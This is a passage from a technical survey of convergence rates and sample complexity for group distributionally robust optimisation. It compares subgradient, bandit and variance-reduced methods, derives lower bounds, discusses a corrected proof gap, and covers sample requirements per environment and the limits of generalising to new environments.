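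Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, point out that the version of the ball method for groups of examples relies on repeated bisection searches, and that evaluation counts leave out the computation these searches require.

For linear models with squared error, Manoj and Patel solve systems of linear equations instead of taking gradient steps. They bring the largest root-mean-square error within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum using about

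min(rank, m)^{1/3}/ε^{2/3}

such solutions, where the rank is the number of independent inputs. Unlike the bounds for gradient methods, this does not worsen when inputs are nearly collinear. The standard alternative, an interior-point method, needs about √m·log(1/ε) solutions. It is therefore better for high accuracy or few environments. With 10,000 environments and at least as many independent inputs, Manoj and Patel's bound is the smaller one only for ε above about 0.1.

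### Comparing the rates

All the methods in the table assume convex risks. The third column omits constants, and for the ball method also logarithms.

| Method and further assumptions | Step size | Steps to reach error ε | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgradient; gradients at most G | D/(G√T) | (DG/ε)² | m risks, 1 gradient |
| Subgradient; also curvature at least α | 2/(α(t + 1)) | G²/(αε) | m risks, 1 gradient |
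| Gradient descent on soft maximum; L-smooth, gradients at most G | 1/(L + G²/μ) | (DG/ε)²·log m + LD²/ε | m risks, m gradients |
| Accelerated descent on soft maximum; same assumptions | 1/(L + G²/μ) | DG·√(log m)/ε + D√(L/ε) | m risks, m gradients |
| Linearised maximum; L-smooth | 1/L | LD²/ε | m risks, m gradients, quadratic programme |
| Linearised maximum; also curvature at least α | 1/L | (L/α)·log(1/ε) | m risks, m gradients, quadratic programme |
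| Accelerated linearised maximum; L-smooth | 1/L | D√(L/ε) | m risks, m gradients, quadratic programme |
| Ball method (2021); gradients at most G | Ball radius ε/(2G·log m) | (DG/ε)^{2/3} balls | m risks, then sampled gradients |

### What a penalty changes

Adding a ridge penalty of (α/2)‖θ‖² to the worst-case risk makes the objective strongly convex with constant α, even if the risks are only convex. The subgradient method then converges at the 1/T rate with step sizes of 2/(α(t + 1)).

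The penalty can also keep the gradients bounded without projection. Each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − αη_t, then subtracts η_t times the gradient of the worst risk. If that gradient is never longer than G, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues' argument shows that, after the first step, the parameters stay within G/α of zero and the full gradient, including the penalty, is at most 2G. This works for losses with bounded slopes, such as absolute error, but not for squared error.

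The faster rate applies to the penalised objective, whose minimiser can have a higher worst-case risk than θ*. The excess is at most (α/2)‖θ*‖², because otherwise θ* would have a lower penalised value. Keeping the excess below ε/2 requires an α of about ε/‖θ*‖², and the number of steps is then of order G²‖θ*‖²/ε², the same as without the penalty. Ridge therefore speeds up convergence when the penalty is wanted for another reason, such as limited data, but it does not reduce the order of the number of steps needed to approach the unpenalised minimum.

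Penalising differences between environments can change the permitted step size even when the objective stays convex. In the two-variable example, minimax risk extrapolation with γ = 15 gives the risk at s = 49, which raises L from 22.4 to about 258. The standard step size falls from about 0.045 to 0.004, and gradient descent would diverge with the old one. With the smaller step size, the number of iterations hardly changes, because the smallest curvature rises by nearly the same factor as L.

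When the penalty is not convex, the tangent inequality fails, so the proofs of all the rates in the table fail too. In the earlier one-parameter example of variance risk extrapolation, a strong penalty creates two minima with a local maximum halfway between them. Gradient descent that starts at the local maximum never moves, because the gradient there is zero. Averaging can also make the result worse, since the average of the two minimisers is the local maximum.

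Without convexity, the remaining guarantees concern stationary points. *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018) treats functions that become convex after adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖². It bounds the gradient of a smoothed version of the objective. When that gradient is small, the iterate is close to a nearly stationary point, which need not be a minimum. For smooth but non-convex risks, *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) proves that any deterministic method based on full gradients needs on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations in the worst case to bring the gradient of the smoothed objective below ε.

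## How do the rates change when gradients come from random samples?

With randomly sampled gradients, the error still falls as 1/√T, as it does for the subgradient method, but the number of samples needed also grows with the number of environments, m. Bringing the worst-case risk within ε of its minimum takes on the order of m·log(m)/ε² samples, and no method can do it with fewer than order m/ε². The 1/T rates of the previous section relied on exact gradients and cannot be achieved with sampling noise.

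These results assume that every risk is convex and that the algorithm can draw unlimited fresh examples from any environment. Because each example is new, the bounds apply to the true risks and cover optimisation and estimation error together.

### The game as an algorithm

The subgradient method computes all m risks to find the worst environment. One example from each environment is not enough to find it. Suppose the losses in two environments are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so both risks are 1/2. If one loss is sampled independently from each environment, the larger is 0 only when both are 0, so it averages 3/4 instead of 1/2.

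The weighted form of the worst-case risk avoids this bias. Write

φ(θ, q) = q_1 R_1(θ) + … + q_m R_m(θ)

For fixed weights this is an ordinary average, so samples give estimates of its value and gradient that are correct on average. In the basic algorithm, the weights start equal and each round has three steps:

1. Draw one example from every environment and compute its loss ℓ_e and the gradient g_e of that loss.
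2. Move the model from θ to θ − η_θ(q_1 g_1 + … + q_m g_m), and return to the nearest allowed point if the step leaves the allowed region.
3. Multiply each weight q_e by exp(η_q ℓ_e), then divide all the weights by their sum.

For example, if the losses are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 and η_q is 1, equal weights become 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 after one round. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the third environment would have 98 per cent of the weight. Changing the weights gradually matters in practice, since Sagawa and colleagues observed instability in an earlier algorithm that picked the environments with the worst average loss at each step.

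Steps 2 and 3 are both forms of stochastic mirror descent, which can measure the size of a step by something other than squared distance. For the weights, it uses relative entropy, which produces the multiplication in step 3. The bounds contain log m because that is the relative entropy between putting all the weight on one environment and weighting them equally.

### Why the duality gap bounds the error

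The duality gap is another name for the optimisation error that Bai and colleagues use. For a model θ̄ and weights q̄ it is

gap(θ̄, q̄) = max over q of φ(θ̄, q) − min over θ of φ(θ, q̄)

By the weighted form of the worst-case risk, the first term equals R_max(θ̄) and the second is at most min R_max. Subtracting gives

R_max(θ̄) − min R_max ≤ gap(θ̄, q̄)

The gap is useful because each player's regret can be bounded separately. As in the repeated game described earlier, regret compares a player's total with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Let θ̄ and q̄ be the averages of the models and weights over T rounds. Since φ is convex in θ and linear in q,

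max over q of φ(θ̄, q) ≤ max over q of the average of φ(θ_t, q)

min over θ of φ(θ, q̄) = min over θ of the average of φ(θ, q_t)

Subtracting the second line from the first, then adding and subtracting the average of φ(θ_t, q_t), gives

gap(θ̄, q̄) ≤ (model player's regret + weight player's regret)/T

If both regrets grow as √T, the gap shrinks as 1/√T. As with the subgradient method, the guarantee is for the average model.

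### Sampling environments uniformly

Sagawa and colleagues use only one example per round. Their algorithm picks an environment e uniformly at random, draws an example from it, multiplies q_e by an exponential of the loss, renormalises, and takes a gradient step scaled by q_e. It takes less than 5 per cent longer to run than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. On average, the worst-case risk of the average model exceeds the minimum by at most

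2m√(10(B_Θ²·B_∇² + B_ℓ²·log m)/T)

Here B_Θ is the greatest length of an allowed parameter vector, B_∇ is the greatest length of the gradient on a single example, and B_ℓ is the largest possible loss. The first product reflects how far the parameters may have to move and how large their gradients can be, and the second reflects the same for the weights. The constant 2√10 comes from a general theorem on mirror descent that Nemirovski and colleagues proved in 2009.

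The factor m comes from sampling environments uniformly. Each environment is selected with probability 1/m, so an estimate of its loss that is correct on average must be m times the observed loss when the environment is selected and zero otherwise. The model's gradient is scaled in the same way and becomes m·q_e·g_e. Nemirovski's theorem depends on the size of these estimates, so B_∇ and B_ℓ become m·B_∇ and m·B_ℓ, and m factors out of the square root. Since the error is proportional to m/√T, the number of samples needed to reach a given error is proportional to m².

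Carmon and Hausler, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, kept uniform sampling but capped the large estimates, which reduced the number of samples needed to order m·log(m)/ε². Their guarantee holds only on average over the random draws.

### Sampling every environment

The basic algorithm, with one example from every environment in each round, needs no factor m in its estimates. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, analyse it for losses between 0 and 1 and gradients no longer than G. Let D² be the difference between the largest and smallest values of ‖θ‖²/2 over the allowed parameters. For a ball around zero, D is B_Θ/√2. The step sizes are

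η_θ = D²·√(8/(5T(D²G² + log m)))

η_q = log(m)·√(8/(5T(D²G² + log m)))

and the expected duality gap after T rounds is at most

2√(10(D²G² + log m)/T)

This bound has the same form as that of Sagawa and colleagues, but without the m. A version that holds with 95 per cent probability replaces the leading 2 with about 15. Each round uses m examples, so the total number of samples is of order m·log(m)/ε² if D and G are constants.

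### Choosing environments as a bandit problem

Zhang and colleagues also give a method that draws one example per round and needs a total number of samples of the same order. It picks environment e with probability q_e instead of 1/m, so the expected gradient on that example equals the weighted gradient used in the model player's update. The sampled gradient doesn't have to be rescaled, so its length never exceeds G.

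The weight player has a harder task because it sees the loss in only one environment. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the one played. Zhang and colleagues use a bandit algorithm called Exp3-IX. For the chosen environment it computes

s_e = (1 − ℓ_e)/(q_e + γ)

and sets s to zero for all the others. It then multiplies each weight by exp(−η_q·s_e) and renormalises. Dividing by q_e would make the estimate correct on average, since the environment is the chosen one with probability q_e. Adding γ keeps the estimate from becoming huge when q_e is tiny. With m = 10 and T = 78,000, γ is about 0.0009, so an environment with weight 0.001 gets an estimate of at most about 540 instead of 1,000. The price is a small bias that makes rarely sampled environments look slightly worse than they are, which encourages the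 algorithm to revisit them.

A short calculation shows why the rate contains √m and not m. Ignore γ. The estimate for environment e is at most 1/q_e, and it is non-zero with probability q_e. In the regret analysis for multiplicative updates, the square of each estimate counts in proportion to the environment's weight. Environment e therefore contributes at most

q_e × q_e × (1/q_e)² = 1

and all m environments together contribute at most m per round. The resulting regret bound is log(m)/η_q + η_q·mT/2, which is √(2mT·log m) at the best step size. Dividing by T gives a rate of order √(m·log(m)/T).

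Zhang and colleagues set η_θ = 2D/(G√(5T)), η_q = √(log(m)/(mT)) and γ = η_q/2. The expected gap is then at most 2√5·DG/√T + 3√(m·log(m)/T) plus smaller terms.

The table compares the three bounds for m = 10 and ε = 0.1. The last column includes all the constants, with B_ΘB_∇, DG and the largest loss set to 1.

| Method | Samples per round | Order of total samples | Order only, m = 10, ε = 0.1 | With constants |
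|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, uniform sampling | 1 | m²·log(m)/ε² | 23,000 | 1,320,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, every environment | 10 | m·log(m)/ε² | 2,300 | 132,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, bandit version | 1 | m·log(m)/ε² | 2,300 | 78,000 |

The bandit version needs 78,000 rounds, while the version that samples every environment needs 13,200 and so may finish sooner on hardware that processes ten examples at once. The comparison also depends on DG, because the model's term in the bandit bound is not multiplied by m. With DG = 10, the bandit version needs about 465,000 samples and the version that samples every environment needs about 4.1 million.

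### Why order m/ε² samples are necessary

Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, prove that no algorithm can do much better. Their hard problem has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. In each environment the loss is a small term that depends on θ plus the result of a coin toss, which is 0 or 1. With μ_e as the probability of a 1, the risks are

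δ(1 − θ) + μ_e in environments 1 to m − 1

δθ + μ_m in environment m

If all the coins are fair, the minimum worst-case risk is 1/2 + δ/2, at θ = 1/2. If one of the first m − 1 coins has probability 1/2 + δ instead, the minimum is 1/2 + δ, at θ = 1. No θ works well in both cases, because the worst-case risk is at least δ/4 above the minimum for any θ of at least 3/4 when the coins are all fair, and more than δ/4 above it for any smaller θ when one is biased.

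An algorithm that reliably gets closer than δ/4 must therefore detect whether one of the coins is biased. Distinguishing a fair coin from one with bias δ takes on the order of 1/δ² tosses. Since any of the first m − 1 coins might be the biased one, the algorithm has to toss each of them that often. When all the coins are fair, at least one of these m − 1 coins gets no more than T/(m − 1) tosses on average. If that is too few, the data look nearly the same whether or not that coin is biased. Taking δ proportional to ε gives the lower bound of order m/ε². Ignoring constants, this is 1,000 for m = 10 and ε = 0.1, compared with 2,300 for the upper bounds.

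Strong convexity doesn't remove the 1/ε² either. The earlier risks (θ + 1)² and (θ − 1)² tie at θ = 0, but the second may be higher by a small amount δ. If it is, the tie moves to θ = δ/4, and the worst-case risk at θ = 0 is about δ/2 above the minimum. Finding the new minimum requires estimating the difference between two noisy risks to within about δ, which takes on the order of 1/δ² samples however curved the risks are.

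### A gap in an early proof

The 2022 paper by Soma and colleagues also contained the first bandit algorithms for group DRO. One of them updated the weights using a different entropy, the Tsallis entropy. Soma and colleagues stated that this algorithm's error was of order √(m/T), with no logarithm, which would have matched their lower bound.

Zhang and colleagues found that the proof did not establish this. It used regret bounds that hold against weights fixed before the algorithm runs, but the duality gap compares the returned model with the weights that are worst for that model, and these depend on the random samples.

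For example, suppose an algorithm returns a model with risks of 0.6 and 0.4 in two environments half the time, and a model with risks of 0.4 and 0.6 the other half. Its expected risk is 0.5 for any fixed weighting of the environments, but its worst-case risk is always 0.6.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues report a related problem in a 2022 method by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, which drew one example from every environment and reused the set for m rounds. From the third of these rounds on, the model depends on the reused examples, so their losses are biased estimates of its risks. Haghtalab and colleagues later switched to a bandit algorithm.

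In a January 2025 revision of *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2022), Soma and colleagues resolve the problem for the rate that includes the logarithm. They acknowledge that the old regret bounds cover only fixed comparisons, and they replace the first algorithm's weight update with EXP3P, a bandit method whose regret bound holds even when the comparison depends on the algorithm's past choices. The expected error is then of order √(m·log(m)/T), the same as for Zhang and colleagues' bandit version. Moving from sampled losses to true risks adds only a term of order √(log(m)/T).

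The revision does not rescue the rate without the logarithm. The theorem for the Tsallis version now bounds only

φ(θ̄, q*) − φ(θ*, q*)

where θ* and q* are a fixed pair of optimal model and weights. This quantity can be small when the worst-case risk is not. In the hard problem with fair coins, q* puts half the weight on environment m and the other half on the rest, so φ(θ, q*) is the same for every θ. Every model then satisfies the bound, including the worst one. One sentence in the revision still describes the Tsallis version as matching the lower bound, which the new theorem does not support.

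It is not known whether any algorithm can remove the factor log m. Zhang and colleagues cite a conjecture that the Tsallis entropy cannot remove it in bandit problems where the losses change in response to the player's choices, as they do here. The Tsallis version does well in practice. Soma and colleagues trained linear models to predict income from US census data, using six environments defined by race and sex. All the methods converged at a rate of roughly 1/√T, and both of Soma and colleagues' methods were faster than that of Sagawa and colleagues. The Tsallis version came within 0.0001 of the minimum after a million iterations. In experiments with artificial data, the advantage over uniform sampling grew as the number of environments rose from 10 to 100.

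### Step sizes without a fixed end point

The step sizes so far depend on T, whereas an "anytime" algorithm needs no such choice and has a guarantee after every round. Zhang and colleagues obtain one by letting the step sizes shrink. For the version that samples every environment, they replace T with the current round t and change the constant 8/5 to 2. For the bandit version they use

η_θ = D/(G√t), η_q = √(log(m)/(mt)), γ = η_q/2

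and return averages weighted by step size. Both error bounds grow by a factor of order log t. After 10,000 rounds, the anytime bound for the version that samples every environment is about 3.7 times the bound with fixed step sizes.

Bai and colleagues remove this logarithm. They make each environment's new weight proportional to exp(−η_t × the sum of its estimates s_e from all past rounds). The current step size η_t applies to the whole history, whereas in mirror descent each past estimate keeps the step size of its own round. The algorithm can return plain averages, and its error after t single-sample rounds is of order √(m·log(m)/t).

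Their algorithm also allows the number of samples to vary between rounds, as it might when human reviewers or medical experts have limited time to label examples. In a round with r ≥ 2 samples, it picks one environment according to the weights and r − 1 others uniformly. It then divides each observed value of 1 − ℓ_e by the probability of observing that environment. With only one sample it uses the Exp3-IX estimate. If round j has r_j samples, the error after t rounds is of order

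(1/t)·√(log(m)·(m/r_1 + … + m/r_t))

If every round uses the same number of samples, r, the total needed is of order m·log(m)/ε² for any r from 1 to m. Varying the number between rounds is less efficient. For example, alternating between one and nine samples averages five per round, but the bound is 5/3 times as large as with five in every round.

### Repeated passes over a fixed data set

Most training data sets are finite, and algorithms pass over them many times. If the algorithm draws examples at random from the stored data, the same theorems apply to the empirical risks, but they no longer cover the estimation error. Because the data set is finite, the algorithm can also occasionally compute an exact gradient over all the data, which allows variance reduction.

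Variance reduction saves a reference model θ̃ and its exact gradient. For a random example z, it then estimates the gradient at θ by

gradient of the loss on z at θ − gradient of the loss on z at θ̃ + exact gradient at θ̃

The first two terms are nearly equal when θ is close to θ̃, so the noise shrinks as both approach the solution. This restores an error of order 1/T for smooth losses.

Yu and colleagues apply the idea to group DRO in an algorithm called ALEG. An outer loop computes the exact quantities, and an inner loop takes variance-reduced steps with mirror prox, a version of the extragradient method for mirror descent. ALEG needs on the order of m√(n·log m)/ε gradient evaluations, where n is the average number of examples per environment.

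For m = 10, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, this is about 1.5 million evaluations, ignoring constants. Extragradient steps on the full data would take about 100 million, and the bandit method about 23 million. Carmon and Hausler's method does not require smooth losses. For N separate losses, it takes on the order of N/ε^{2/3} + 1/ε² evaluations, up to logarithms, or about 11 million with N = 100,000.

ALEG's order is lower than the bandit method's only when ε is below √(log(m)/n), which is about 0.015 here. With 10,000 examples per environment, the estimated risks are already likely to have an error of about that size. Variance reduction therefore mainly speeds up the part of training that reduces the optimisation error below the estimation error.

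### When only a few environments can be the worst

The lower bound relies on environments with almost identical risks. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) shows that fewer samples are enough when a clear gap separates the high-risk environments from the rest. A problem is (λ, β)-sparse if, for every allowed model, there is a set of at most β environments whose risks all exceed those of the remaining environments by at least λ. The set may change from model to model.

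Their algorithm first draws a batch of examples from every environment. In each round it uses this batch to estimate the current model's risks, sorts them, and looks for the first drop of at least 0.7λ. Only the environments above the drop take part in the bandit step. This is a "sleeping bandit" problem, in which some of the slot machines are unavailable in each round. For a model with d parameters, the total number of samples is of order

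m·d/λ² + (D²G² + β)/ε²

up to logarithms. The first term pays for the initial batch and does not depend on ε. In the second, β has replaced m. Nguyen and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (D²G² + β)/ε², so the dependence on β is close to the best possible.

Suppose there are 100 environments and 10 parameters, with β = 5 and λ = 0.2. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the term D²G², the sparse method needs about 75,000 samples to reach an error of 0.01, while the ordinary method needs a million. For an error of 0.1, the sparse method needs more samples than the ordinary one, about 25,500 compared with 10,000, because its initial batch accounts for most of the total.

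The condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every allowed model. In the example with X1 and X2, environment two has the higher risk for almost every model, but the risks are equal at the causal model (1, 0). If that model is allowed, no positive λ satisfies the condition with β = 1. In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues find that the condition holds near the best model, which is weaker than the definition requires.

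The user may not know a suitable λ. A second algorithm finds the best value, which adds a logarithmic factor to the rate. However, it has to search a fine grid over the parameter space, which is impractical for large models. A third algorithm runs efficiently and needs on the order of (D²G² + max(log m, β))·log(m)/ε² samples, provided ε is much smaller than the best λ.

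## How many samples are needed from each environment?

A learner with a fixed data set needs on the order of (d + log m)/ε² samples from each environment to bring the worst-case risk within ε of its minimum, where m is the number of training environments and d measures the complexity of the allowed models. The environment with the fewest samples limits the guarantee. A learner that can choose where to draw its next sample needs only about (d + m)/ε² samples in total, instead of dm/ε². These counts apply only to the training environments, and more samples from them cannot show how a model will perform in a different environment.

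### From optimisation error to true risk

After T steps on stored data, the excess worst-case risk is at most the optimisation error plus twice the largest sampling gap, as noted earlier. To derive this bound, let θ_T be the returned parameters, θ* the minimiser of the true worst-case risk, and Δ the largest gap between empirical and true risk over all allowed models and all m environments. If no single risk changes by more than Δ, the largest risk doesn't either, so

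R_max(θ_T) ≤ R̂_max(θ_T) + Δ

R̂_max(θ*) ≤ R_max(θ*) + Δ

The optimisation error is R̂_max(θ_T) − min R̂_max, and min R̂_max is at most R̂_max(θ*). Combining these facts gives

R_max(θ_T) − min R_max ≤ optimisation error + 2Δ

The gap counts twice because sampling can make the returned model look better than it is and the best model look worse. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) uses the same argument for an exact minimiser, so only the 2Δ term remains.

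Δ has to cover every allowed model because the algorithm picks θ_T after seeing the data. For one model in one environment with n samples and losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the gap exceeds t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). With N models there are mN gaps, so the probability that any of them exceeds t is at most 2mN·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

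Δ ≤ √(log(2mN/δ)/(2n))

With 1,000 models, ten environments, 10,000 samples in each and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.025. With 1,000 environments it would be 0.030, so extra environments add little to the number of samples needed from each one.

When there are infinitely many models, a complexity measure d replaces log N. For binary classifiers, d is usually the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the allowed classifiers can label in every possible way. The gap is then of order √((d + log(m/δ))/n). The log m comes from dividing the permitted failure probability δ among the m environments, as *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) does explicitly.

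### When more iterations stop helping

The subgradient method has an optimisation error of order 1/√T. With d = 10, m = 10 and all the constants set to 1, the bound on the excess worst-case risk is 1/√T + 2√(12.3/n).

| Steps T | Optimisation error | Total bound, n = 10,000 | Total bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.170 | 0.107 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.008 |

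With 10,000 samples per environment, the two terms are equal after about 200 steps. Going from 10,000 steps to a million takes a hundred times the computation and lowers the bound by only 0.009.

When the sample sizes differ, Δ depends on the smallest. For example, if one of the ten environments has 100 samples and the others have 10,000, the estimation term rises from 0.07 to 0.70, which is too large to be of much use for a loss between 0 and 1.

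The two-variable example shows that the effect is not just a weakness of the proof. The worst-case solution there has true risks of 0.68 in environment one and 0.80 in environment two. If the noise is normal and each environment supplies 100 samples, the standard error of the difference between the two empirical risks is about 0.15, which is larger than the true difference of 0.12. Environment one therefore appears to have the higher risk in roughly a fifth of data sets. Raising environment two's sample to 10,000 only reduces that share to about a ninth, because most of the remaining sampling error comes from environment one.

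### Weighting environments by their sample sizes

Sometimes no more data can be collected from the smallest environment. Let the m environments have sample sizes n_1 ≥ … ≥ n_m. The simplest single-pass method draws one example from every environment in each round and stops when the smallest environment runs out of examples. Its error is of order √(log m/n_m).

Zhang and colleagues use the leftover data by giving each environment a scale factor p_e that grows with its sample size, as in the excess-risk variant described earlier. Their weighted group DRO minimises the largest value of p_e·R_e, and they present two algorithms for this.

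The method runs for n_1 rounds and includes environment e in each round with probability p_e = n_e/n_1. Dividing each sampled loss and gradient by p_e would correct for the missed rounds, but it can enlarge them by a factor of n_1/n_m, and the resulting error is worse than if the method stopped early. Zhang and colleagues leave out the division, so the sampled gradients match, on average, the gradients of the scaled risks instead of the original ones. The error for environment e is then of order √(n_1·log m)/n_e.

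The other algorithm, like the excess-risk variant, uses larger batches for larger environments. It runs for n_m/2 rounds, with batches of n_e/n_m examples from environment e. It needs smooth risks and takes mirror-prox steps, whose error depends on the noise in the gradients as well as their size. The error for environment e is of order (1/n_m + 1/√n_e)·log m.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the errors for three sample sizes are as follows.

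| Samples in the environment | Stopping early | Random inclusion | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The last two columns bound how far R_e can exceed p*/p_e, not how far it can exceed the smallest worst-case risk. Here p* is the smallest achievable value of the largest scaled risk. In the batch version, p_e is 5.5 for the environment with 10,000 samples and 1 for the one with 100. If the best model has a risk of 0.2 in every environment, p* is 1.1, so the bound on the smallest environment's risk is 1.1 plus the error. This guarantees nothing, because no loss exceeds 1. The method is therefore most useful when one model has a risk near zero in every environment. The excess-risk variant needs only a model that is nearly the best in every environment.

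### The error in the coefficients

Interpreting a model also requires knowing how accurate its coefficients are. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) answers this question when there are labelled data from m environments and many unlabelled inputs from a target environment, such as a new hospital with patient records but no confirmed diagnoses.

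Conditional group DRO keeps the target's own distribution of inputs. It assumes that the distribution of the outcome given the inputs is some mixture of those in the training environments, and minimises the risk for the worst mixture. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. For linear classifiers the problem becomes

minimise over θ the largest value, over environment weights q, of θ·(q_1μ_1 + … + q_mμ_m) + S(θ)

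The vector μ_e describes how inputs and classes go together in environment e, and S depends only on the target inputs.

Guo and colleagues prove that the distance between the estimated and true coefficients is at most of order √(d/n), where d is now the number of inputs and n is the smallest training sample. They assume bounded inputs, an n much larger than d³, and far more unlabelled target inputs than labelled examples. The vectors μ_e must also be linearly independent, which rules out identical environments. The constant in the bound grows as the vectors get closer to being linearly dependent.

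A simpler argument gives only (d/n)^{1/4}, because strong convexity bounds the squared distance in terms of the error in the objective, which is of order √(d/n). With ten inputs and 10,000 samples, √(d/n) is about 0.03 and (d/n)^{1/4} is about 0.18, ignoring constants. To get the faster rate, Guo and colleagues replace S with a quadratic approximation around the estimate. The best weights then solve a quadratic problem, the coefficients follow from an explicit formula, and a small error in the μ_e causes at most a proportional error in the weights and coefficients.

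Even with the fast rate, ordinary confidence intervals can fail. In simulations with two similar environments of 400 examples each, the estimated weight on the first environment varied from 0 to 1 across data sets, and the coefficient estimates did not follow a normal distribution. Guo and colleagues instead recalculate the weights under many small random changes to the μ_e and build their intervals from the results.

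### Choosing which environment to sample

If the number of samples from each environment is fixed, the total needed is of order dm/ε², ignoring logarithms. Multi-distribution learning studies learners that can choose where to sample as they go. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) reports that the optimal total for such learners is of order (d + m)/ε². For d = 100, m = 50 and ε = 0.1, this reduces the total from 500,000 samples to 15,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

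Finding a good classifier means comparing all the allowed classifiers, so the number of samples needed depends on d. The saving comes from the fact that testing a single classifier in a single environment requires a number of samples that doesn't depend on d.

In the simplest case, some classifier makes no errors in any environment. The learner pools the environments equally and finds a classifier with an average error below ε/2, so its error exceeds ε in fewer than half of them. The learner then tests this classifier in each environment, sets aside those where it does well, and repeats with the rest. About log₂ m rounds are enough, each using on the order of d/ε samples for learning and m/ε for testing.

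This leaves different classifiers for different environments. To get a single classifier, Haghtalab and colleagues keep all the environments but increase the weight of those where the latest classifier did badly. After the last round, most of the classifiers do well in any given environment, so their majority vote does well in every environment.

If every classifier makes some errors, most algorithms again use the game between a model player and a weight player. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, two papers from 2024 achieve the optimal order of sample complexity for classes with a finite VC dimension. The m/ε² term also appears in the lower bound for convex losses.

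### Fewer rounds of sampling

Adaptive sampling can be slow because each round has to wait for the results of the one before. Earlier algorithms with the optimal sample size needed about log(m)/ε² rounds, or 46,000 for m = 100 and ε = 0.01. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this to about √m rounds, or 10 in the same example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also show that any algorithm within the optimisation framework behind most existing ones needs a number of rounds that grows at least as a power of m, so doing much better would require a different approach.

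When a perfect classifier exists, learning in r rounds takes on the order of (d·m^{2/r} + m)/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound contains a factor of m^{1/r}, so using few rounds unavoidably requires some extra samples.

The proof uses environments of unequal difficulty. Suppose that out of 100 environments, one takes 10,000 samples to learn, ten take 1,000 each, and the other 89 take 100 each, but the learner doesn't know which is which. With three rounds, it can draw 100 samples from every environment, then 1,000 from each of the 11 it has not yet learned, then 10,000 from the last one, for a total of 31,000. With two rounds, it has to skip one of these steps, for example by drawing 1,000 from every environment at the start, and the total exceeds 100,000.

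### Noisy and expensive labels

In a single environment, a small amount of structure in the label noise can reduce the number of samples from order d/ε² to d/ε. It is enough that the best classifier is correct with a probability clearly above one half at every input. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, show that this saving does not fully carry over to many environments. Even if all of them share the same best classifier and the learner may return a different classifier for each, the number of samples is at least of order

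d/ε + m·min(1/ε², d/ε)

The second term is the number of samples needed for testing. In each environment, telling an error rate of 25 per cent from one of 25 per cent plus ε takes about 1/ε² samples, while learning the best classifier from scratch instead takes d/ε. For d = 1,000, m = 50 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 600,000 samples, compared with 105,000 if the total were (d + m)/ε and five million for learning each environment separately. For d = 10, separate learning takes only about 50,000 samples, and no method improves on that order.

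Labels are often more expensive than unlabelled examples. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, consider a learner that has unlimited unlabelled examples but must request each label. Their algorithm keeps a set of plausible classifiers, requests labels only for examples on which they disagree, discards the classifiers that do badly, and then lowers its target error.

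Let ν be the lowest achievable worst-case error, and let κ be the disagreement coefficient, which measures how much of the data near-optimal classifiers still disagree about. If ν is at most ε/100, the number of labels is of order κ(d + m)·log(1/ε). Otherwise it is of order

κ(d + m)(log(1/ε) + ν²/ε²) + mν/ε²

For d = 100, m = 50, κ = 2 and ε = 0.01, perfect classification takes about 1,400 labels, compared with 15,000 for a learner that labels every example. With ν = 0.1, these rise to about 81,000 and 165,000, so the advantage shrinks from elevenfold to twofold. Zhang and Zhou prove that the term mν/ε² is unavoidable for learners that must return one of the allowed classifiers.

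### Why more samples cannot reveal a new environment

All these results would still hold if the learner knew the m training distributions exactly. They do not cover environments outside that set, and a short argument shows that they cannot.

Two worlds can have the same training environments but differ in a new environment, where the inputs are the same and every label is flipped. A classifier with error a in the first world's new environment has error 1 − a in the second's. Any algorithm receives the same training data in both worlds, so it returns the same classifiers with the same probabilities. Its expected errors in the two new environments therefore add up to one, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

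Some restriction on new environments is therefore necessary. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, require them to stay close to a reference distribution, which is the average over all possible environments. Let r be the density of a new environment divided by the reference density, and let C be the largest possible average of r² under the reference. Their own bound also involves the curvature of the space in which the model represents its inputs, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality alone shows how a limit on C can help. For losses between 0 and 1,

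R_new(f) ≤ √(C·R_ref(f))

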